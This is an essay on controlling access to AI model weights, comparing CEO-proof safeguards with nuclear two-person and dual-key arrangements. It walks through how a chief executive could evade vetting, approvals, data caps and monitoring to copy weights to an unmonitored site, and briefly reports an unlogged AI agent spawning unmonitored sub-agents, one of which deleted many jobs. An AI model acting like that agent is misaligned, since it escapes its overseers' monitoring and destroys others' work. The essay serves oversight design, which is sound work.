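Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes industry-wide recommendations that explicitly cover chief executives. They apply once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. At that point, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that prevent employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the company's rules on internal use. The blogger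 thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed this when an earlier version introduced it.

However, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Its plan for that stage includes keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, but does not mention the chief executive. But if Anthropic had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would require a strong argument "along the lines of" the recommendations, and would delay its work until it had that argument or lost its lead.

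The chief executive would also have a large say in whether the argument was strong enough. Under Version 3.4, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only when Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that it adds little to the risks other developers already create.

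The protections in use aim for less than the recommendation does. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's latest risk assessment, Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders from the scope of its weight security, and no leading AI developer currently meets the higher standard. Existing controls may make it harder for Anthropic's chief executive to take the weights, but Anthropic does not claim they would stop him.

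### A chief executive asks for a copy

Suppose Daniel is the chief executive of an AI company that has adopted every control described so far. He tells two vetted engineers, Ines and Raj, to send a full copy of the weights to a new data centre. He says this will keep the company running if its main site fails. In fact, he privately controls the new site and wants a model that no one monitors. The company's rules allow the chief executive to choose storage sites. Ines files the request and Raj approves it.

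| Control | What it is meant to establish | Why Daniel's order passes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | The engineers are reliable and nobody has bribed them | Both are honest and think they are doing their jobs |
| Physical security key | The person making the request really is Ines | She is |
| Written justification | The request has a business purpose | Companies often keep backups, and the reason came from Daniel |
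| Second approval | Another authorised employee agrees | Raj confirms that Daniel gave the instruction |
| Time limit | Access ends when the work does | The engineers finish in time or renew the request |
| Cap on outgoing data | Nobody can quickly move a large file unnoticed | Security staff raise the cap for an approved transfer |
| Monitoring | Every access matches an approval | This one does |
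| Threshold custody | Enough keyholders consent | The keyholders are employees who hear the same explanation |

The cap on outgoing data is the clearest example of a control that can stop a thief but not a leader. Sending the weights takes a little over nine days with the file size and cap from the earlier illustration (8 trillion bits ÷ 10 million per second = 800,000 seconds). If security staff raise the cap a thousandfold for an approved transfer, it takes about 13 minutes. Daniel only has to ask them to raise it, while a thief would have to persuade or trick them.

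Closer supervision, such as a shared session, would not help either. Raj would see Ines send the weights to the address Daniel gave them both, which is what he expected to see.

To stop Daniel, one of the engineers would have to doubt his reason and refuse. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Ines alone would complete the transfer 95 times in 100. If Raj must also agree and decides independently, the transfer still goes ahead about 90 times in 100 (0.95 × 0.95). Adding Raj therefore cuts the danger by 5 per cent, whereas a second person cut the danger from a rogue insider about twentyfold in the earlier illustration. The reduction is even smaller if Raj takes Ines's willingness as a sign that nothing is wrong. The result depends heavily on the chance of refusal. If each engineer refused half the time, adding Raj would cut Daniel's chance of success from 50 per cent to 25 per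 cent.

The engineers have some advantages over a missile crew. They have days instead of minutes, so Raj could look up who owns the data centre or ask the finance department whether the company has a contract with it. Daniel, as chief executive, also answers to a board of directors, whereas a president has no superior who can forbid a launch. If the board had prohibited Daniel from moving weights on his own authority, his order would be invalid, and Ines and Raj could cite the rule. Sole authority over weights is therefore a company's choice, and the company could instead require an outsider's consent.

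### What a witness and a record are worth

Defenders of two-person control can reply that Daniel had to involve two other people. Ines and Raj know where the copy went, and the company has a record of his request and the reason he gave. If he had been able to copy the weights himself, he could have done it without telling anyone. A leader who expects to be questioned later may decide not to try.

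This argument is stronger for model weights than for nuclear weapons. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, so a crew's testimony would come too late to prevent the harm. A thief might need weeks to set up and misuse a stolen copy of the weights. If Raj became suspicious the next morning, the board might have time to dismiss Daniel and get a court to order the data centre to shut down the machines.

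However, a witness must realise that something is wrong. Ines and Raj believe they helped set up a backup. The record shows a proper request and two approvals, so it would help Daniel's defence at first. It becomes evidence against him only when someone learns who really controls the site.

A witness also needs to be able to report to someone who does not answer to the leader. Anthropic has improved its reporting channels. Under Version 2.2, employees could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Version 3.4, they can also go to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns in public. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one of the possible recipients must be a board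 member.

Version 3.4 does not include the same promise for reports about the chief executive, although a separate Anthropic policy on reporting may cover them. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unproven ones, and prompt notice of any that prove correct and involve a serious safety risk. An engineer's suspicion about a backup site might therefore take up to three months to reach the board if nobody could confirm it sooner, and by then Daniel could have had his copy for a long time.

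Finally, the record has to exist and be out of the leader's control. ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an AI agent a task on a very sensitive group of computers. The company was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents, which also ran without monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record. The incident did not involve an executive or any known ill intent, but a leader with the power to exempt people from logging could deliberately create the same gap.

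The people who examine the record may also depend on the leader. On a page about its policy's history, Anthropic (2026) lists the security measures it was planning in October 2024, including regular checks of who had accessed the weights and an "Executive Risk Council", sponsored by company executives, to oversee its security programs. These plans were not binding and may have changed. Such a council could be very effective at making managers take security seriously, but its members would be in an awkward position if a suspicious request came from one of its executive sponsors.

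How much a witness deters a leader also depends on why the leader wants the copy. If Daniel wants an advantage in business, he has a career and a fortune to lose, and the risk of Ines and Raj testifying may stop him. If he expects the copy to put him beyond the reach of the board and the courts, he has little reason to fear their testimony.

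## The case for a second key outside the leader's command

Daniel got his copy of the weights because everyone who had to approve it worked for him. Advocates of a second key would also require consent from someone he does not command. Such an arrangement is called a dual key, and it requires two separate governments or organisations to agree. States have divided control over nuclear weapons in several ways, most of which restrained generals. The arrangement for American Thor missiles in Britain also restrained heads of government, but it covered only 60 missiles.

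### Civilian custody of the first American bombs

In January 1947, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the American nuclear stockpile passed from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency run by five commissioners whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Divided custody was practical because the nuclear core of early bombs was a separate capsule. The armed forces could hold the rest of the bomb while the AEC kept the capsules, so a general who wanted to start a nuclear war would first have had to get the capsules from civilians.

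The armed forces disliked the Atomic Energy Commission's custody of the atomic bomb. In July 1948 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked President Truman to transfer custody to them. He argued that the people who would have to use the bomb needed to be familiar with it, and that a handover between agencies could cause delay in an emergency. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, argued that so destructive a weapon should stay in civilian hands. Truman agreed with Lilienthal and, according to Forrestal's published diaries, did not want a lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop an atomic bomb.

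The AEC could not have refused Truman himself. The 1946 act let the president direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he ordered it to transfer nine capsules to the Air Force, and it did. President Eisenhower transferred many more as the services spread weapons across their bases. Newer designs had the core sealed inside, so civilians no longer had a separate capsule to withhold. President Johnson gave the military the AEC's last finished weapons in 1967.

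AEC custody therefore constrained the military and not the president. It may have constrained the military less than the law implied, because soldiers guarded the storage sites. General Curtis LeMay, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1948, described an informal understanding with the custodian who held the key in *Strategic Air Warfare* (1988), a volume of interviews with retired generals. He said he had sent someone to talk to the custodian because he meant to take the bombs if he woke up one morning to find Washington destroyed, and that the custodian did not object.

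### The Thor missiles in Britain

Between 1958 and 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in eastern England, within range of Moscow. The Americans kept custody of the warheads, as US law required. The two countries' 1958 agreement made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments".

The launch equipment enforced this agreement. A British officer had the key needed to launch the Thor missile, and an American officer had the key needed to arm its warhead, so either could prevent a nuclear strike by refusing to use his key. The two officers of a Minuteman crew also need each other to launch, but both obey the same president, while the Thor officers took orders from different governments.

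The split could therefore constrain a head of government. Harold Macmillan, prime minister for most of this period, and the American president each needed the other's agreement to fire a Thor. Neither could dismiss the other's officer, and each had his own intelligence services and advisers.

However, this arrangement restrained the president only from launching the Thors. By 1962 the United States had more than 20,000 other nuclear weapons, so a president who wanted to attack the Soviet Union could have done so without them. Macmillan could likewise have used British bombers carrying British bombs. Neither government is known to have tried to launch a Thor against the other's wishes, so nobody knows how well the keys would have worked in a real dispute. They would have had to work fast, because a countdown took only about 15 minutes.

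American bombers in Britain were covered by a similar promise but had no second key. Under a 1952 communiqué, the two governments would decide jointly whether to use the bases in an emergency, but no physical control would have stopped a bomber from taking off. When American cruise missiles arrived in 1983, the British government declined a dual key, partly because it would have had to buy the missiles, and relied on the 1952 understanding instead.

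A physical veto can also be weak. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases in 1960 with members of Congress's atomic energy committee. He saw allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and only one American sentry with a rifle to stop an ally from taking off with them. The tour helped persuade the US government to put coded locks on the weapons.

### Soviet warheads and the Russian briefcases

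In the early 1950s, the ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons also stored them. Around the end of the decade, custody passed to the 12th Main Directorate, a special branch of the Defence Ministry separate from the missile forces. Accounts differ on how large a role the KGB, the security service, played in guarding the warheads.

The Soviet deployment to Cuba in 1962 followed this pattern. Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov was in charge of the warhead depots, which were miles from the missile regiments, so a regimental commander acting alone would have had no warheads for his missiles. But Beloborodov and the regimental commanders all served under General Issa Pliyev, the commander of Soviet forces on the island. As the crisis worsened in late October, Pliyev had some of the warheads moved closer to the missiles. Separate custody made it harder for his subordinates to act without him, but it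 constrained Pliyev much less.

Separate custody of the warheads was no obstacle to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, because the custodians and the missile forces both answered to the leadership he headed. His colleagues could remove him, as they did in October 1964, but that power did not depend on custody of the warheads and would probably have been too slow to stop a launch. Separate custody also became less important as the Soviet Union began keeping missiles on alert with their warheads attached.

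In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff are each believed to have a nuclear briefcase. The public evidence does not establish that two of the three must agree to a launch, though popular accounts often infer this. The briefcases are communication terminals, and the extra ones may be there to keep a link open if an attack kills the president. Under Russia's published nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, the decision belongs to the president. Even if the equipment does require a second official's code, the president can replace that official, as Vladimir Putin replaced his defence minister in May 2024.

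### Two proposals for the United States

In *The President and the Bomb*, a 2018 article in Foreign Affairs, political scientist Richard Betts and law professor Matthew Waxman, both of Columbia University, proposed a check on the president's power to order the first use of nuclear weapons. If the United States were neither under nuclear attack nor about to be, the military could carry out such an order only after the defence secretary certified that it came from the president and the attorney general certified that it was lawful.

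This would bring two senior civilians into a decision that a president could otherwise make without them. It would also help a general who doubted an order's legality, because he would have an answer from the government's chief lawyer. But neither official would certify that the strike was wise, so a reckless attack on a genuine military target might pass both tests.

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would give the second vote to Congress. Their Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would forbid the president to spend money on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A president cannot dismiss Congress, so this would constrain him much more than the Betts–Waxman plan. But the 2017 version let the president determine whether an enemy had already launched a nuclear attack, so he could have escaped the restriction by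 misreading a warning or lying about one.

Markey and Lieu first introduced the bill in 2016 and have reintroduced it in every Congress since, most recently in 2025. Neither chamber has passed it, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first. Its chances may be better in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu will join the House leadership in January. But a president is unlikely to sign a bill that limits his own authority, and the Democrats alone are well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto.

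### The defence of sole authority

Defenders of sole authority first argue that it is faster. In the few minutes before missiles land, a second official might be asleep, out of contact or dead. If an attack leaves a 90 per cent chance of reaching any one official, the chance of reaching both is only 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). An enemy could also plan to kill the second official first.

Both proposals make an exception for a nuclear attack, but defenders reply that the exception is hard to apply. Satellites might show an enemy fuelling its missiles, or a biological attack might kill thousands. In either case, lawyers could disagree about whether a nuclear response would count as first use, and the president might have to wait for their answer.

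A second key could also weaken deterrence. The United States has long suggested that it might use nuclear weapons first to defend an ally from a massive conventional invasion. An enemy that expected the attorney general or Congress to block such a strike might be more willing to invade, and allies who expected the same might build their own bombs. A public debate in Congress would give the enemy time to hide its forces or strike first.

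Defenders add that voters across the country elect the president, but not the defence secretary or the attorney general. If an appointed official can overrule the president on the gravest decision of his term, voters have less control over it. This argument is weaker against Congress, because voters elect it too and the Constitution gives it the power to declare war.

Finally, defenders point out that officials whom the president can fire make poor checks. A president determined to strike can dismiss a defence secretary who refuses to certify the order and turn to an acting one. The requirement would then slow the response to an emergency without stopping the president it was meant to restrain.

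The argument from speed is much weaker when no missiles are on the way. The deterrence argument is harder to judge because nobody knows how much an enemy's decision depends on American certification rules. Elections are a weak safeguard against nuclear war because the voters may not survive to vote in the next one. The point about dismissal seems right, but it supports choosing a better keyholder at least as well as it supports having none.

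### What makes a second key binding

A second key constrains a leader if its holder does not depend on the leader for appointment, pay or continued employment, has independent information, and can block every way of carrying out the act. The nuclear cases and proposals show why each condition matters.

Suppose any given defence secretary has an 80 per cent chance of refusing to certify a wrongful order. A president who could not replace the secretary would fail 80 times in 100. If he can try three people in turn, he fails only if all three refuse, which happens about 51 times in 100 (0.8³). With ten people, he fails about 11 times in 100. These figures overstate the strength of the safeguard, because a president would not choose replacements at random. In October 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general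 resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. The third-ranking official dismissed Cox that evening.

Control over appointment and pay has a similar effect, although it works more slowly. A leader can choose a keyholder who rarely objects, and a keyholder who hopes his contract will be renewed has a reason not to object.

The holder also needs independent information, because someone who hears only the leader's side will approve an order justified by a plausible lie. The attorney general in the Betts–Waxman plan would have to rely largely on the president's subordinates to decide whether a target was military. The British government, by contrast, could form its own view before allowing a Thor launch.

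Thor's main weakness as a check on an American president was that he could bypass it, since Macmillan's veto covered only those missiles and not nuclear war as a whole. LeMay's understanding with the AEC's custodian was another kind of bypass, which made the lock pointless even though it was still intact. Whether anyone can close every route to a set of model weights is partly a technical question.

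A holder who meets all three conditions is free to refuse, but may still be too timid, careless or corrupt to do it.

### A second key at an AI company

Most of the defence of sole authority does not apply to AI companies. Taking an extra day to copy a file is unlikely to expose a company to enemy attack, and the public did not elect its chief executive. A delay could still be expensive if a rival released a similar model first, but the company could usually plan ahead. The warning about officials whom the leader can dismiss does apply, since a chief executive can dismiss an employee more easily than a president can replace a cabinet member.

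The board of directors is an obvious candidate for the second key because it hires the chief executive, but a board can give way under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and within five days agreed to take him back, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive. Lau and colleagues report that the board changed its position by 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. A board that gives way within a week over the chief executive's job might also give way over the weights.

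An outside trust could be more independent. Suppose Daniel's company gives keys to three trustees. A court or a public body appoints each for a single fixed term, and their salaries come from a fund that the company paid into in advance and cannot take back. They employ their own engineers and can read the company's access logs. When Daniel asks to copy the weights to a backup site, they check who controls the site and withhold their keys if he does.

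The system needs separate thresholds for the trustees and for Daniel's employees, so that every copy requires the trustees' approval. If instead any three of six keyholders can approve a copy, and three of the six are Daniel's employees, he never has to ask the trustees.

Threshold custody can put part of the key outside the leader's command by splitting the key twice. Suppose the key is again 7, and Ana, Ben and Chi work for Daniel. Whoever sets up the system picks a random number, say 4, as the company's part, and the remainder, 3, becomes the trustees' part. Each employee holds a different point on a line that meets the vertical axis at 4, and each trustee holds a different point on a line that meets it at 3. Any two employees can recover the 4, but they need two trustees to recover the 3 and reach 7. Whoever set up the system must also destroy any record of the 7, or that person could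 use the key without anyone's consent.

Choosing how many trustees must agree is a smaller version of the always/never dilemma. The table illustrates a case in which each trustee mistakenly approves one wrongful request in ten, is out of reach 5 per cent of the time, and acts independently of the others.

| Trustees who must agree | Wrongful requests they approve | Time when enough are available |
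|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 19% | 99.75% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 90.25% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 99.3% |

Requiring approval from two of three trustees is a good compromise on these assumptions. But if the trustees all rely on the same memo from Daniel, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the true rate of wrongful approvals could be close to the 10 per cent that a single trustee would allow.

### Consent to release, but not to shut down

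A company could require the trustees' consent to release the weights but not to shut the model down. Release here means sending a copy outside the secured environment, publishing it, or running a version without safeguards. The rules differ because a mistaken shutdown costs some revenue and annoys customers until the company restarts the model, whereas nobody can reliably recall a copy that has left.

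The Minuteman system has a similar asymmetry, since a prompt launch takes two crews but one crew can start to inhibit it.

The asymmetry also protects the company from its trustees. A keyholder with a veto over everything could threaten to halt the business unless the company met his demands. If he can block only releases, the company can keep serving customers from its own machines during a dispute. It can also act immediately, without his approval, if the model starts behaving dangerously.

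Shutting down must not include deleting the weights, however. Deletion is irreversible, and a chief executive might order it to destroy evidence, so it should need the trustees' consent too. A fire or flood might force the company to move a copy within hours, so the trustees could approve a few backup sites in advance, after checking who owns them.

This design would constrain Daniel only when he wanted to carry out one of the listed acts. He could still misuse the model inside the secured environment if the company's ordinary controls let him. Adding more acts to the list would close some gaps, but it would also give the trustees more say over daily work and give researchers more reason to look for ways around the trustees.

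### The outside evaluators of 2026

The outside oversight that AI companies accepted in 2026 mostly gives outsiders information rather than keys. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

OpenAI has since published details of its first agreements. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get "deep access", which can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. The evaluators will publish findings, although Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

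This provides more independent information. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. An evaluator who can read the code and question the engineers is much better placed to judge them. But the announced work consists of assessments and reports, and OpenAI does not need an evaluator's approval to release a model or copy its weights.

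They also partly fail the test of independence. OpenAI chose them, and they may hope to be chosen again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), which reported the remark, describes a remedy from Governor Newsom's expert panel, under which the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting the companies hire them.

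The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* reports that the policy framework Anthropic published in June would leave outside evaluators free to state publicly whether they agreed with a company's safety conclusions. The government, not the evaluators, would be responsible for blocking or discouraging a dangerous deployment. Public disagreement could embarrass a company into waiting, but it would do little to stop a chief executive who no longer cared about the company's reputation.

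The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI cites it as one reason for its new assessments. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could ignore them. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had complained in a letter to the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

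Two later initiatives have the same weakness. Seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed independent assessments in a declaration announced in Paris on 9 November. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body, which The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says would operate without government oversight.

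Decisions about whether a model is safe enough to proceed remain inside the companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee is the closest thing in that process to a keyholder outside the chief executive's command, but it is still part of the organisation he helps run.

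### Federal examiners and kill switches

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy document that appeared in November 2026 with no named author, proposes placing federal examiners inside AI companies. It draws on how the United States handles nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. Government agencies would set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. Examiners with full access to facilities and models would check whether a company's safeguards, including those against theft, were adequate.

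These examiners would meet two of the three conditions, because a chief executive could not appoint, pay or dismiss them, and they could see things for themselves. But *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) does not say they could block a release or a transfer of weights. It says they would "identify and address" national security risks, which could mean anything from writing a report to issuing an order. The proposal is modeled partly on the oversight of banks and nuclear power plants, where federal regulators can order a firm to stop. AI examiners with similar powers would have something closer to a veto.

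Keyholders who work for the executive branch would be a weak check on a president who wanted the weights for himself, because he heads that branch. A design meant to restrain both the chief executive and the president would need a keyholder whom neither could remove.

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November, comes closer to a veto than the evaluators, the accord or the framework. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to show powerful new models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which would have 30 days to review each one and could take 30 more. A company could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. A chief executive could therefore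 benefit from a slow review, whereas a Thor missile could not have been launched while a key was missing.

The bill is still in committee, and current policy is much more permissive. President Trump's June executive order set up voluntary government access to models for up to 30 days before release and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Even so, the government has already stopped a company without a formal veto. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites the export-control order against Anthropic in June and warns that a process with no published criteria leaves such decisions to White House discretion. The White House can use that discretion to bind a chief executive, but it can also choose not to.

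Other proposals would let officials stop a model already running. Newsom's panel wants California to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which is separate from his nuclear bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast reports that the act covers only systems that companies offer to others.

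These powers would fit the asymmetric design, in which stopping a model is easier than releasing it. They would not give anyone a say over custody of the weights. Daniel never meant to offer his private copy to customers, so he would not need the NSA's approval to deploy it. Officials could use their power to shut it down only if they knew it existed.

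## Would keyholders refuse an order from the top?

Unless someone outside Daniel's company holds a key, stopping him depends on whether Ines or Raj refuses to help. Most of the evidence about people in their position comes from the armed forces, and some from psychology laboratories.

### What the law asks of a soldier

A member of the US armed forces who wilfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful command commits a crime, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death. The military's rules for deciding whether an order is lawful limit the room for refusal. Under *Article 90 (10 U.S.C. 890)* (2019), part of the Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful unless it is "patently illegal", such as an order to commit a crime. A subordinate who disobeys risks conviction if a military judge later rules that the order was lawful, and acting on conscience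 or religion does not excuse him.

Soldiers must refuse some orders. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints the Defense Department's examples, including orders to fire on shipwrecked people and to kill defenceless captives. Following orders is a defence only if the soldier did not know they were unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. But the department does not expect subordinates to search their orders for legal flaws, and it limits their duty to refuse when they are not competent to judge whether an order is lawful. A launch officer who knows neither the target nor the reason for the attack has little basis for judging a launch order.

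The law is vague about orders that are neither routine nor atrocious. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order. It also doesn't make obeying one a crime in itself, although a soldier can still be tried for any crime he commits by obeying.

Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) adds that soldiers may consider only some of the legal limits on their government, mainly those that protect human dignity, and that courts have rejected disobedience as a way to test the rest. One of its examples is Michael New, an Army medic who refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia that he considered unlawful. A court martial convicted him, and he lost his appeals. A common legal objection to a nuclear first strike is that Congress has not authorised a war. An officer who refused on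 that ground would be closer to New's position than to that of a soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners.

Colangelo (2018) argues in *Duty to Disobey* that people have a legal duty to disobey illegal nuclear strike orders and may face criminal and civil liability if they carry them out. He reasons that nuclear weapons differ from conventional ones in kind as well as scale, which changes the usual legal calculations. Even if he is right, an officer would have only a few minutes before a launch to recognise that the order was illegal.

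Officers who refuse together also risk a charge of mutiny. Anyone who refuses orders in concert with another person, intending to override lawful military authority, commits mutiny, which too can be punished by death. Two officers who honestly believed an order was illegal would probably lack that intent, but a court could disagree and sentence them to death. That risk may discourage them from even discussing a refusal.

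In a UMass Amherst (2025) poll of 818 active-duty service members, 80 per cent understood that they may have a duty to refuse an order. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory that ran the poll, calls it "a murkier question" whether they would actually disobey. She and a co-author note in Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They're Aware of Their Duty* that the military conditions troops to obey and does not train them in legal nuances.

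Even talking about the duty has become risky. In November 2025, several members of Congress, all military or intelligence veterans, made a video about refusing unlawful orders. POGO's *Refusing Unlawful Orders* reports that the president accused them of sedition and that the Defense Department investigated one of the senators.

### Kehler's testimony

General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017 that the military could refuse an illegal nuclear order. In *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (2017), he wrote that a nuclear strike, like any other attack, must serve a military purpose, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

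Senator Ben Cardin asked whether Kehler could have disobeyed a president who ordered a disproportionate first strike. Kehler said yes, and agreed that he would have had to judge for himself whether the strike was legal even if the White House had told him it was.

In the transcript hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, Kehler said he would have told the president that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. Senator Ron Johnson asked, "And then what happens?" Kehler admitted that he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said the president would probably have the defence secretary order the commander to act. If the commander still resisted, the president could replace either of them, although McKeon thought the country would then face "a real constitutional crisis".

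Senator Todd Young doubted that officers could tell when to refuse. He asked what legal standard they would apply and whether anyone trained them to apply it. Kehler replied that everyone in uniform learns the law of armed conflict, but he could not describe the standard from memory. This lapse is less serious because he would have had lawyers beside him when deciding whether to refuse an order. His reliance on them suggests that refusing would begin with a legal discussion, which takes time.

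Two other senators worried that officers would refuse too readily. Marco Rubio warned against "bunker lawyers" who would disobey any order they disliked, and James Risch said the president would decide quickly and lawyers would not get involved. A general who refused could therefore expect some members of Congress to blame him.

Kehler's testimony shows that at least one former commander thought he had a duty to refuse an unlawful order. It is weaker evidence that he would have refused, because he never received such an order and had already retired when he testified. He also expected senior commanders to settle legal questions for the launch crews. He recalled that as a young missile officer he had no way to know whether a target was legal. If senior commanders approve an unlawful order, the crews have little reason to stop it.

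Advance legal review does not fully solve this problem. Kehler explained that lawyers examine prepared strike options before commanders offer them to the president. But an option that would be lawful as retaliation might be unlawful as an unprovoked surprise attack, and a launch crew would receive much the same message in both cases.

Peter Feaver, who testified alongside Kehler, thought refusal was much more likely when an angry president wakes the military than when the military wakes the president to report an attack. In the first situation, he expected many people to ask why before they cooperated. In the second, he expected the system to carry out whatever the president ordered. Daniel's request is closer to the first, because no emergency prevents Ines and Raj from asking questions.

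### Schlesinger and the last weeks of Nixon

James Schlesinger, who later led one of the reviews after the Minot flight, was defence secretary when President Nixon resigned in August 1974. He is said to have told the military to check unusual White House orders with him first. Taylor, writing for Warfare History Network, quotes Schlesinger's account of a meeting that July with General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Schlesinger said he told Brown that every White House order had to come to Schlesinger immediately.

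Taylor writes that Brown later confirmed this. But in the words Taylor quotes, Brown describes the normal process, in which troop orders pass through a Pentagon command centre, so the president could not send one without the Pentagon knowing. That is consistent with Schlesinger's story but does not show that Schlesinger changed anything.

Newspapers reported the story within weeks of Nixon's resignation. TIME cites a front-page New York Times article of 25 August 1974, which said that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had acted to keep the White House from giving units unauthorised orders. The Washington Post had published the story three days earlier, and the historian Gil Troy suspects that Schlesinger himself leaked it to the Post, according to Pearls and Irritations, an Australian website. The newspaper reports may therefore not be independent of Schlesinger's own account.

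History News Network rejects the story because no document or official supports Schlesinger's version. The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* counters that most historians believe it and that nobody would write down such an order. The lack of documents is weak evidence against a private conversation. Schlesinger probably said something of the kind to Brown, but it is hard to know how far the instruction went or whether commanders would have followed it.

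Nobody refused an order, and Nixon is not known to have given one that the instruction would have covered. If he had, officers would have had to choose between obeying the president and obeying a secretary he could dismiss.

### Milley in January 2021

The best-known recent case involves General Mark Milley, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs when a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to a Japan Times (2021) summary of a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, Milley was alarmed by President Trump's behaviour and told senior officers to follow the process of consulting him if they received an order to attack, including with nuclear weapons. He asked each officer to agree aloud and reportedly considered their answers an oath. The book compares this to what Schlesinger did.

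Milley described it less dramatically when he testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee that September. He said that Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, had called him on 8 January to ask whether the president could launch nuclear weapons. He told her that only the president could order a launch but that the president did not launch the weapons alone. Milley then reviewed the procedures with his staff and told the acting defence secretary about Pelosi's call. He denied trying to put himself in the chain of command.

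Both accounts say Milley held a meeting about launch procedures, but they differ on whether he was reminding officers of an existing rule or asking them for a personal commitment. Woodward and Costa relied on anonymous interviews, while Milley had a strong reason to present his conduct as routine, since adding a condition to the president's authority could have cost him his job. Trump gave no nuclear order, so nobody refused one. Even in Woodward and Costa's version, the officers promised only to consult Milley and did not say they would disobey the president.

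### Arkhipov on submarine B-59

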